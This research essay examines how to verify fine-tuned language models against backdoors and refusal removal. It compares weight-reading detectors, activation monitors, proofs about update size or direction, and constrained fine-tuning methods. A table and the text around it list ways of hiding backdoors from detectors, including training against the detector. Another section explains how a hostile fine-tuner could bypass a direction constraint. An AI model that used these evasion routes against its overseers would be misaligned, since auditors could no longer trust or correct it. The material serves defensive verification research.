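Lelle found that a lower rank weakened the backdoor. With 25 poisoned training examples in a 1.5-billion-weight model, the trigger worked 52.8 percent of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on the ordinary task stayed at 95 to 97 percent. The smaller adapter probably learned the rule more slowly. It has about 9 million numbers, so lack of space can't be the reason. At rank 16, 25 examples were only just enough to make the attack reliable, so an attacker restricted to rank 8 might need more. Larger models needed fewer examples. At 7 billion weights and rank 16, 15 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96 percent.

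### A large change from 26 bytes

The argument from capacity works for stored documents, and it would also work for behaviour if a small amount of information could make only a small difference to what a model does. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They took a few fixed directions from each of the base model's matrices, mixed them using fixed random numbers, and trained only a short list of mixing weights that many matrices shared. Their best-known run trained 13 numbers (26 bytes).

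Reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics word problems, with rewards for correct answers, raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 76 to 91 percent when 13 numbers were trained, and to 95 percent with 120. Training a single number raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, training 13 numbers raised accuracy to only 83 percent.

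The size of the gain on these problems is uncertain, because another table in the paper, from a separate evaluation, lists the base model at 88.2 percent on the same benchmark. The effect is clearer across six mathematics benchmarks, five of them harder. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and fine-tuning all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 percent. The 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

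Twenty-six bytes is too little to store much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the ability, and the update made it use that ability more often. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. They explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by the amount of information in its training signal. Each attempt at a problem earns a yes-or-no reward, which carries at most one bit. With four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, the whole run supplies at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A worked solution contains far more than one bit, and the model can't separate the useful parts from the incidental wording, so training pushes it to store both.

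The result sharply limits what a verifier can conclude from a cap on storage. Refusing a request is closer to using an ability than to storing a document. A model that declines to explain something dangerous may still contain the explanation, so an update that removes the refusal may not need to supply it. Morris and colleagues trained only mathematical skills, so they didn't show that 13 numbers could remove refusals, but the single refusal direction in many chat models suggests that it wouldn't take many. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, which is evidence against capacity limits becoming more useful as models grow.

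### Are bounded updates easier to read?

Even if a bound can't exclude a harmful update, it might make one easier to find by limiting how much an auditor has to examine. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, sorted from strongest to weakest, with the columns at right angles to one another and the rows likewise. An update of rank 8 has only eight products, so an auditor can examine all of them. An update from full fine-tuning can have thousands. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured how much the strongest 16 products contain in three full fine-tunes of a small model. For one of the matrices in each layer, they typically held 15 to 19 percent of the update's squared norm, so an auditor who read only those 16 would miss most of the change.

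Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these products to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, they took the 20 strongest output directions of the update to the two matrices that write the layer's results into the model's running state. They recorded how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction on normal traffic, and flagged any input that fell outside the normal range for any direction. Across nine sets of backdoored models, which included LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes, this method caught 93 to 100 percent of triggered inputs the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of normal inputs.

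A rank limit would help here, in theory. After n − 1 normal inputs, the chance that the next normal input sets a new high or low in a given direction is 2/n. With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, the chance of a false alarm on that input is at most 2,560/n. If the update to each of the two monitored matrices has rank at most 8, each layer has only 16 directions to watch. Watching all of them lowers the bound to 1,024/n and covers every change to those matrices. But the method detects a backdoor only when someone triggers the backdoor, so an auditor can't use it to establish in advance that a model is safe.

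Bulut tried to judge models before deployment. A script turned each weight update into a one-page list of the words it affected most, and a language model, GPT-6 Astra, read the page along with a short description of the update's intended purpose. Some updates contained a backdoor that made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the customer had asked for the new address, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A structural bound can't distinguish a requested change from a backdoor, because it contains no information about what the customer wanted.

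The same reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, although they had rank 8 or 16. This was partly because one of the page's two tables covered a feedforward layer, and the adapters changed only attention matrices, so that table was empty. The other table covered attention, but it listed the telltale word for only 7 of the 48. But when Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that had become more likely, the reviewer caught 41 of the 48 without seeing the trigger.

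Other evidence doesn't show that lower rank makes backdoors more visible either. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector that classified every held-out adapter correctly, and they measured how well the poisoned and benign groups separated at different ranks. At the layer they used, the separation score rose from 0.61 at rank 8 to 0.75 at rank 32. The choice of layer mattered much more, and at one of the earlier layers the score was only 0.07.

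Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the same backdoor into a model with 4 billion weights, once with a rank-8 adapter and once with full fine-tuning. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Their best method translates the strongest directions of an update into words, and it ranked a word associated with refusal first for the adapter and seventh for the full fine-tune. But it ranked refusal words just as highly for a control adapter, which was trained on the same prompts to refuse every harmful request. The method detected that training had changed something about refusal in both adapters, but it couldn't tell which one had the backdoor.

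Detectors also need calibration, which requires facts that an endpoint proof doesn't supply. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Model size matters too. At 1.5 billion weights, poisoning shifted the norm-based measure that best indicated it by about four times that measure's normal variation between clean adapters. At 7 billion, the shift was only about a quarter of the normal variation. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their perfect scores on smaller models, so their results don't show how well the method would work at 7 billion weights.

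The training method can matter even more. Paul calibrated a detector on adapters trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then tested it on adapters built by directly inserting a chosen direction. The detector scored every inserted adapter as healthier than every trained one, for an AUC of zero. The inserted adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so they weren't realistic attacks. An auditor relying on an endpoint proof wouldn't know how the fine-tuner had made the update, and so wouldn't know which calibration to use.

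Behavioural tests transferred better between model sizes in Lelle's experiments. One test ran each adapter on a range of opening phrases, using a threshold set on models with 1.5 billion weights. In a small sample of adapters for 7-billion-weight models, it flagged all six poisoned adapters and cleared the one clean adapter. The phrases didn't include the trigger but included some that resembled it, which an auditor wouldn't normally know to choose.

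### Ways of hiding from a weight reader

Khilar tried to identify the trigger as well as flag suspicious models. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, the method measures how much fine-tuning changed what the early layers compute from it. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base ranked the vocabulary very similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with those from several clean fine-tunes. With that comparison, it ranked a piece of the real trigger first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in full fine-tunes of models with about 360 million weights.

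Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. also attacked their own methods. The table shows the results and whether a tight limit on each matrix would have prevented the attack. In the examples from Petrowitsch et al., the backdoor made the model bring up whales. The figures for those examples are the rank of the highest whale word in a list of about 72,000.

| Way of hiding | Source | Result | Rank limit of 8 | Norm limit |
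|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging hidden units | Petrowitsch and colleagues | 1st to 101st | Prevents nearly all of it | Prevents it |
| Changing only matrices that read a layer's input | Petrowitsch and colleagues | 1st to 261st | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Adding noise to early layers that training had left alone | Khilar | 0 of 8 triggers named | Prevents it | Leaves it open |
| Training against the detector | Khilar | 2 of 2 triggers named, then 0 of 2 | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
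| Removing traces from ordinary text | Petrowitsch and colleagues | 1st to 8,582nd, for a comparison of outputs | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

Rearrangement changes a model's stored weights without changing what the model does. In a feedforward layer, one set of weights computes hidden units and another matrix combines them. Suppose the output is 3h₁ + 7h₂. If someone swaps the two units along with their weights, the output becomes 7h₂ + 3h₁, which is the same. But the stored weights have gone from (3, 7) to (7, 3), so subtracting the base gives (4, −4). Rearranging thousands of units this way makes the difference very large in every direction, which hides whatever the fine-tuning did.

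Petrowitsch and colleagues don't discuss structural bounds, so this is an inference from their construction. A tight bound should defeat the trick, which works by making the difference large and dense. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02, each column has a norm of about 1.3, and swapping two columns is an update of norm 2.6. A limit of 0.05 therefore excludes even one swap, while a limit of 3.0 allows only one.

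A rank limit is slightly less strict. One swap has rank 1, whatever its norm, so a limit of 8 allows up to eight separate swaps, which move at most 16 of several thousand hidden units. Those swaps could still be strong enough to push a backdoor out of the top four directions, the only ones Petrowitsch and colleagues examine with their method. An auditor who knew the rank limit would examine all eight directions instead.

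This benefit is modest because an auditor who has the base model can probably undo a rearrangement of the hidden units without it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each unit only a little, so the auditor can match each one to the base unit it most resembles.

A rank limit also excludes the noise that Khilar used, because independent noise has full rank. A norm limit doesn't exclude it, because the noise was only as large as an ordinary fine-tune's update, about 0.1 percent of the norm of the weights. The fine-tuner can also skip the noise and leave the early layers unchanged, which any limit on the size of a change allows. When Khilar did this and trained only the later layers, the method identified the trigger in only 4 of 8 cases.

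The other attacks in the table don't depend on making the update large or complex. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a rank-64 adapter for the attack on input-reading matrices, and Khilar used full fine-tuning throughout. Their experiments therefore don't establish that each attack would work at rank 8, but they also give no reason to think that any would fail. A verifier could respond to the attack on input-reading matrices with an endpoint policy that requires those matrices to stay frozen. But LoRA adapters very often change those matrices, so many honest developers would have to train differently.

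Training against the detector is the most worrying attack. Khilar added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change, and the detector failed at every penalty strength for both triggers. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the detector examined, but not after the detector combined the results. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger in these models, though Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads that would produce in clean ones. This attack takes only ordinary skills, and there are also backdoors that no efficient reader can detect.

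No single method resisted all the attacks that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried. Comparing the two models' outputs or activations found the rearranged backdoor and the one in the input-reading matrices, but mostly failed when training had suppressed the telltale words on ordinary prompts. Comparing weights showed the opposite pattern. An auditor should therefore use both methods, which requires access to the weights and the running model.

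### Read the update or prove the bound

A bound helps with inspection only if the auditor can read the update, and an auditor who can read it can check the bound directly, without a proof. An auditor who can't see the weights needs the proof, but gains nothing from knowing that the hidden units are still in order or that reading eight directions would be enough.

A verifier in that position can still query the model. Comparing outputs detected 41 of Bulut's 48 adapters, and it requires only the two models' next-word probabilities on six tasks. The base model is often public, and some companies return these probabilities through their APIs. But the test works the same way without a proved bound, and suppressing the telltale words is a known way to evade such comparisons.

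### Running the detector inside the proof

One solution is for the fine-tuner to prove both that its hidden update satisfies the bound and that a particular detector, run on that update, gives a score below some threshold. This would take much less computation if the update were low-rank.

Computing Khilar's score mostly consists of multiplying the update by the vector for each word in the vocabulary. For a full 4096 by 4096 update, that takes 16.8 million multiplications per word. If the update is BA with rank 8, the prover can multiply by A and then by B, which takes only 65,536. For a model shaped like the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and a vocabulary of 50,000, scoring the 25 matrices in five layers this way would take about 110 billion multiplications. Passing eight or nine words through a 13-billion-weight model takes about as many, and systems such as zkLLM can already prove much more.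 The method would also need nearly two million range proofs for its square roots and comparisons, which would take around 18 minutes at the speed of RoFL, the federated learning system.

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is also a good fit. Four of its five measures depend only on the update's singular values, which for a rank-16 adapter can be computed from a 16 by 16 matrix. The fifth measures how many unusually large entries the update has, so computing it requires every entry.

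So the computation needed for the proof is probably not the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that a fine-tuner has to know the detector to prove anything about its score, and can then train against it. The verifier could keep the choice of detector secret until the fine-tuner has committed to its weights, as with the random points in a rank proof. Secrecy protects a rank proof because each coordinate of the point has about 2²⁵⁵ possible values, but only a handful of detectors have been published, and an attacker could train against all of them. The attacker could also withdraw a model that failed and submit another, unless the verifier kept count of the attempts.

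False alarms are a problem for honest developers as well. An early version of Khilar's test flagged 2 of 6 clean models because both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the updates fixed this. But if a detector running inside a zero-knowledge proof wrongly flags a model, the developer can't clear it up without showing the verifier something about the weights.

A less ambitious option is to reveal a summary. The script that wrote Bulut's pages is fixed and public, so a developer could publish the page for its model with a proof that the script produced it from the committed weights. Customers could then give the page, along with their own description of what they had ordered, to any reviewer they trusted. The page discloses which words the update affects most, which some companies would mind. It seems to disclose little of the training text, since only 2 of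 the pages for 736 clean updates trained on answers containing a particular word listed that word. The page hasn't been shown to resist an attacker who trains against it, because Bulut didn't test one, and it missed all 12 working backdoors that changed a single character of an address. The adapter results also suggest that the page would need a redesign to be useful for the low-rank updates that are easiest to prove things about.

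### Using a trusted auditor

The other option is to let a single auditor read the weights in confidence. The auditor can use detectors that the fine-tuner has never seen, which removes the advantage that defeated Khilar's method. It can also test the model's outputs and investigate anything odd. It can then sign the commitment C*, so that everyone else knows which model it examined.

When there is such an auditor, a structural proof lets the public verify the rank or norm of the update without trusting the auditor. These properties have the least bearing on behaviour of anything in the audit, and the public still has to trust the auditor about refusals and backdoors.

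A proof could be more useful between audits. Suppose a company releases a new version every week and an auditor has time to audit one each quarter. The company could prove that each weekly version differs from the last audited one by at most a small norm, and the auditor could look early at any version that exceeded this limit. The company should be able to produce a proof each week, even for a large model. This would catch a training run that changed the model too much by mistake. But a hostile company could still add a backdoor in the first week after an audit and keep every update within the limit.

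The company's list of commitments would make that riskier. The company has published one for each weekly version, so it can't later produce different weights for any of them. The auditor can ask to open a randomly chosen version from two months ago and examine it with a detector that didn't exist when the company trained it. This requires only the commitments and the company's duty to open them, and works just as well without any proof about the size of the updates.

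## Restricting the direction of an update instead of its size

The ten-step harmful run on Qwen2.5-7B produced a smaller update than any of the ordinary runs, so its effect must have come from the update's direction. A policy could therefore set no limit on an update's size and instead prohibit changes along certain directions.

To state this condition, the verifier puts the protected directions into the columns of a public matrix U and requires UᵀΔ = 0. After fine-tuning, a layer that receives the input x adds Δx to its old output. The condition ensures that this addition never has a component along a protected direction, whatever x is. If U is the single column (1, 1), for example, each column of Δ must sum to zero, as here:

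```
 2  -1
-2   1
```

This update passes, and would still pass if every entry were a million times larger. By contrast, deleting a refusal direction from a matrix's output changes the output only along that direction. Putting the direction in U rules out this deletion, which a rank limit of 1 allows.

The corresponding condition for protecting directions in a layer's input is ΔV = 0. The update Δ then doesn't change the layer's output for any input that is a linear combination of V's columns.

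### Checking the condition with one equation

Once the fine-tuner has committed to its weights, the verifier draws two random vectors, a and b, and asks for a proof that aᵀUᵀΔb = 0. The verifier knows a, U and b, so this is a single linear equation in the committed weights, however many directions U contains.

Suppose UᵀΔ is not zero. In a field of q elements, multiplying it by a random a gives a row of zeros with probability at most 1/q. If the row isn't all zeros, multiplying the row by a random b gives zero with probability 1/q. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 2/q, or about 2⁻²⁵⁴ in the fields these proofs use. If the fine-tuner changes the 1 in the example to a 3, the columns sum to 0 and 2. In the field of 101 elements, the check misses the change only when a or the second entry of b is zero, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

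Unlike the published rank proof, this proof also avoids revealing combinations of hidden weights. If the fine-tuner proves the equation about the difference between the two models, the only value revealed is zero.

For an adapter Δ = BA, the fine-tuner only needs to prove that UᵀB = 0, because UᵀBA is then zero too. For a rank-8 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, B has 32,768 entries, compared with 16.8 million in Δ. If the adapter is merged into the model's weights, rounding makes UᵀΔ slightly nonzero, so the fine-tuner has to prove a small bound instead. With bfloat16 weights near 0.02, rounding typically leaves UᵀΔ with a norm of about 0.002 for each protected direction of length one. The fine-tuner can prove a limit slightly above that by squaring 4,096 numbers per direction, which would take a few seconds at RoFL's speed.

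The verifier can keep a and b secret until the fine-tuner commits, but it has to publish U before training starts, because an honest developer needs U to comply.

### Methods that constrain fine-tuning

Researchers developed methods of this kind to help honest developers keep a model's refusals, without aiming for proofs. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version, which gives a matrix D for each layer, and projects the adapter's update onto the directions that D's columns span. This keeps the update inside a set of directions instead of keeping it out of one.

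That condition would be of little use to a verifier. The difference between two fully trained versions of a matrix normally has full rank, so if D is square, its columns span every direction and every update meets the condition. In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a shortcut that multiplies the update by DDᵀ/‖D‖, where ‖D‖ is the Frobenius norm. The shortcut scales different directions by different factors, which add up to ‖D‖. If D is 4096 by 4096 and has norm 2, the average factor is about 0.0005, so the shortcut mostly shrinks the update. Their results fit this reading. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied the shortcut to every adapted matrix, the model complied with 3.03 percent of harmful requests, the same as before fine-tuning.

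*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the input-side condition in a method called GuardSpace. The method runs 520 harmful prompts through the original chat model and records the inputs to each layer. It then restricts the adapter to directions in which those inputs have no component, so the update has no effect on the recorded prompts. Without this restriction, 52 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses to new harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 3.6 percent for the full method. With 120 recorded prompts the unsafe share was 24.8 percent, and with more than 220 it was 4 to 6 percent.

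*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents WSR-Tune, which rewrites each matrix in new coordinates based on the inputs it receives when the model refuses a request. It freezes the 10 percent of coefficients that most affect the refusals and trains the rest. Each frozen coefficient gives one linear condition on Δ. A verifier could combine all these conditions into one random equation, but computing it takes about 7 billion multiplications for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The LoRA version freezes entries of the two thin matrices separately, so its update doesn't satisfy the conditions exactly.

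The table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning. The safety measures differ, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable. The safety figure for Safe LoRA is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, for GuardSpace the share of unsafe responses, and for WSR-Tune the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The task score is summary quality for Safe LoRA and accuracy in mathematics for the others.

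| Method | Model | Harmful training data | Safety measure, ordinary → constrained (lower is safer) | Task score, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 of 1,100 examples | 2.63 → 1.30 | 50.7 → 49.8 |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10% | 56.0% → 3.6% | 23.8 → 28.0 |
| GuardSpace | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 10% | 30.0% → 3.2% | 66.4 → 65.4 |
| GuardSpace | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 10% | 50.0% → 2.8% | 69.8 → 70.2 |
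| WSR-Tune | Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 20.8% → 6.9% | 41.2 → 39.0 |
| WSR-Tune | Llama-2-13B-Chat | None | 10.0% → 1.4% | 45.9 → 49.6 |
| WSR-Tune | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 8.7% → 6.4% | 21.5 → 22.4 |
| WSR-Tune | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 9.3% → 5.6% | 12.1 → 13.7 |
| WSR-Tune | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 3.6% → 2.7% | 67.3 → 70.8 |
| WSR-Tune | Gemma-2-9B-IT | None | 5.4% → 5.0% | 69.8 → 70.8 |

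GuardSpace has the most impressive results. Even when harmful examples made up 20 percent of the training data, models fine-tuned with it gave unsafe responses 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary LoRA.

It is less clear that freezing is why WSR-Tune works. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 1 percent of the coefficients gave an attack success rate of 6.8 percent, about the same as freezing 10 percent, while freezing 30 percent gave 8.1 percent. Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW, which adjusts each coordinate separately, so changing the coordinates changes the training even if nothing is frozen. They didn't compare against a run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen. If much of the benefit comes from the change of coordinates, a proof that the frozen coefficients didn't change wouldn't establish that benefit, because it doesn't show how the fine-tuner trained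 the model.

### Are there safety directions to protect?

These methods assume that safety occupies directions that ordinary tasks don't need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned chat models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed from each update the strongest directions of the difference between the chat model's weights and its base model's, so that UᵀΔ = 0 for those directions.

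Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Before this training, the Qwen2.5-7B chat model scored 74 percent in mathematics and 1.30 for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Afterwards, it scored 81 percent and 1.96. Removing half of the directions brought the scores down to 75 percent and 1.60, which cost six of the seven points gained in mathematics but undid only a little over half of the added harm. Removing a random half gave 75 percent and 1.48. (The caption on these figures names the opposite projection, which keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest, but half of the directions are gone either way.)

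Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a layer that separated safety from general learning and found none. Updates from harmful training overlapped in direction more with updates from training on mathematics than with those from the original safety training.

These results don't contradict GuardSpace's, because GuardSpace chooses its directions from the inputs that harmful prompts produce, while Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from a difference in weights. But inputs also separate safety from other tasks only partially. In WSR-Tune's coordinates, the frozen directions held 53 percent of the inputs' squared length on new safety examples and 36 percent on mathematics problems. Freezing them therefore restricts much of what the mathematics training could otherwise use, though accuracy fell little in these tests.

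Protecting refusal may also require protecting several directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes "cones" of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, in which removing any sampled direction weakened refusal. A verifier would therefore need at least five columns in U. This restriction is easy to prove and leaves 99.9 percent of a 4096 by 4096 matrix's degrees of freedom available for training. However, researchers found these cones by searching, so the verifier can't be sure that there isn't a sixth direction.

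### What a hostile fine-tuner can still do

An honest developer's training may damage refusals by accident, and a direction condition can block the usual ways this happens. Because the condition applies to the final update, it also rules out, for every direction in U, the late turn towards sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues described.

A hostile fine-tuner can get the same behaviour through an update the policy allows. Suppose an earlier layer computes a value h, which is 4 for harmful requests, and the model refuses when 3h is greater than 6. If the policy protects the weight 3, the fine-tuner can change the earlier layer so that h is 1 for those requests. Then 3h is 3 and the model no longer refuses, even though the protected weight hasn't changed. Extending the policy to the earlier layer helps only if the verifier knows which directions in that layer carry h, and a large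 model may have many other ways to produce the same change.

GuardSpace's tests are some evidence against this worry, because ordinary training on harmful data within the constraint didn't get around it. But nobody in those tests was looking for a way to do so. Hsu and colleagues concede that attackers who know about Safe LoRA may be able to adapt to it.

The input-side condition can, however, constrain even a hostile fine-tuner on a fixed list of prompts. Suppose ΔV = 0 for every changed matrix, where V covers all the inputs that matrix receives while the base model processes a certain prompt. The first layer's output on that prompt is then unchanged, so the second layer's input is unchanged too, and so on through the model. The fine-tuned model therefore gives the same probabilities as the base model for the first token of its answer. If V also covers the text of a refusal, the same holds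 for each later token of that refusal. No rank limit gives a guarantee like this, and realistic norm limits are far too loose to give one.

The list of prompts has to be short. Each token of a prompt contributes one vector to V at every layer, and 4,096 independent vectors span a 4,096-dimensional input space, leaving no direction for an update. At 20 tokens each, about 200 prompts could be enough. GuardSpace's 520 prompts probably exceed this limit, so the method presumably ignores directions in which the recorded inputs have very small components. The model's answers to those prompts would then stay nearly the same, but there would be no guarantee that they stay exactly the same.

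Rewording a request also changes the layer's input. Suppose the part of the new input vector outside the protected directions is 1 percent as long as the whole vector. The update acts only on that part, but it can make that part 1,000 times longer, because the condition doesn't limit the update's size. If Δ also has norm at most 3, the layer's output on an input of length one changes by at most 0.03, although later layers may amplify that change. Using both limits therefore works better than using either alone, at least for requests that resemble the listed ones. But a backdoor's trigger can add a large component that no listed prompt contains, and a verifier who doesn't know the trigger can't include that component in V.

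### Freezing whole layers

The strictest form of the condition sets Δ to zero for every matrix in certain named layers. This form is the easiest to check. If the provider published a separate commitment for each matrix, the fine-tuner can reuse the commitments for the frozen ones, and the verifier only has to compare strings. Rounding isn't a problem either, because unchanged weights aren't rounded again.

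The policy's guarantee depends on where the frozen layers are. If they are the first 16 layers of a 32-layer model and the table of word vectors is frozen too, everything up to and including the sixteenth layer's output is the same as in the base for any given text, even text that contains a secret trigger. A monitor that checks the sixteenth layer's output for signs of a harmful request would therefore work exactly as well on the fine-tuned model as on the base. But the policy doesn't limit how fine-tuning changes the later layers' use of that output. In a model with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, those layers contain about 3.2 billion weights.

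Freezing layers in the middle or at the end guarantees much less. Those layers still apply the same calculation, but the fine-tuner controls their inputs. Freezing individual weights throughout the model has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, then trained the rest on a harmless task. Attacks still succeeded 18.4 percent of the time with half of the weights frozen, compared with 53.8 percent with none frozen. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found freezing safety-related weights wasn't enough to preserve safety.

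A policy also has to specify the right layers. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of scoring how much each layer matters to a model's safety. Two were based on methods for pruning unneeded weights, and two measured how much noise or reduced precision damaged each layer. The pruning scores picked out different layers than the damage scores did, so the choice of score could determine which layers a verifier freezes. Freezing a continuous block from the first layer onwards avoids this choice, and only this arrangement keeps the inputs to the frozen layers unchanged.
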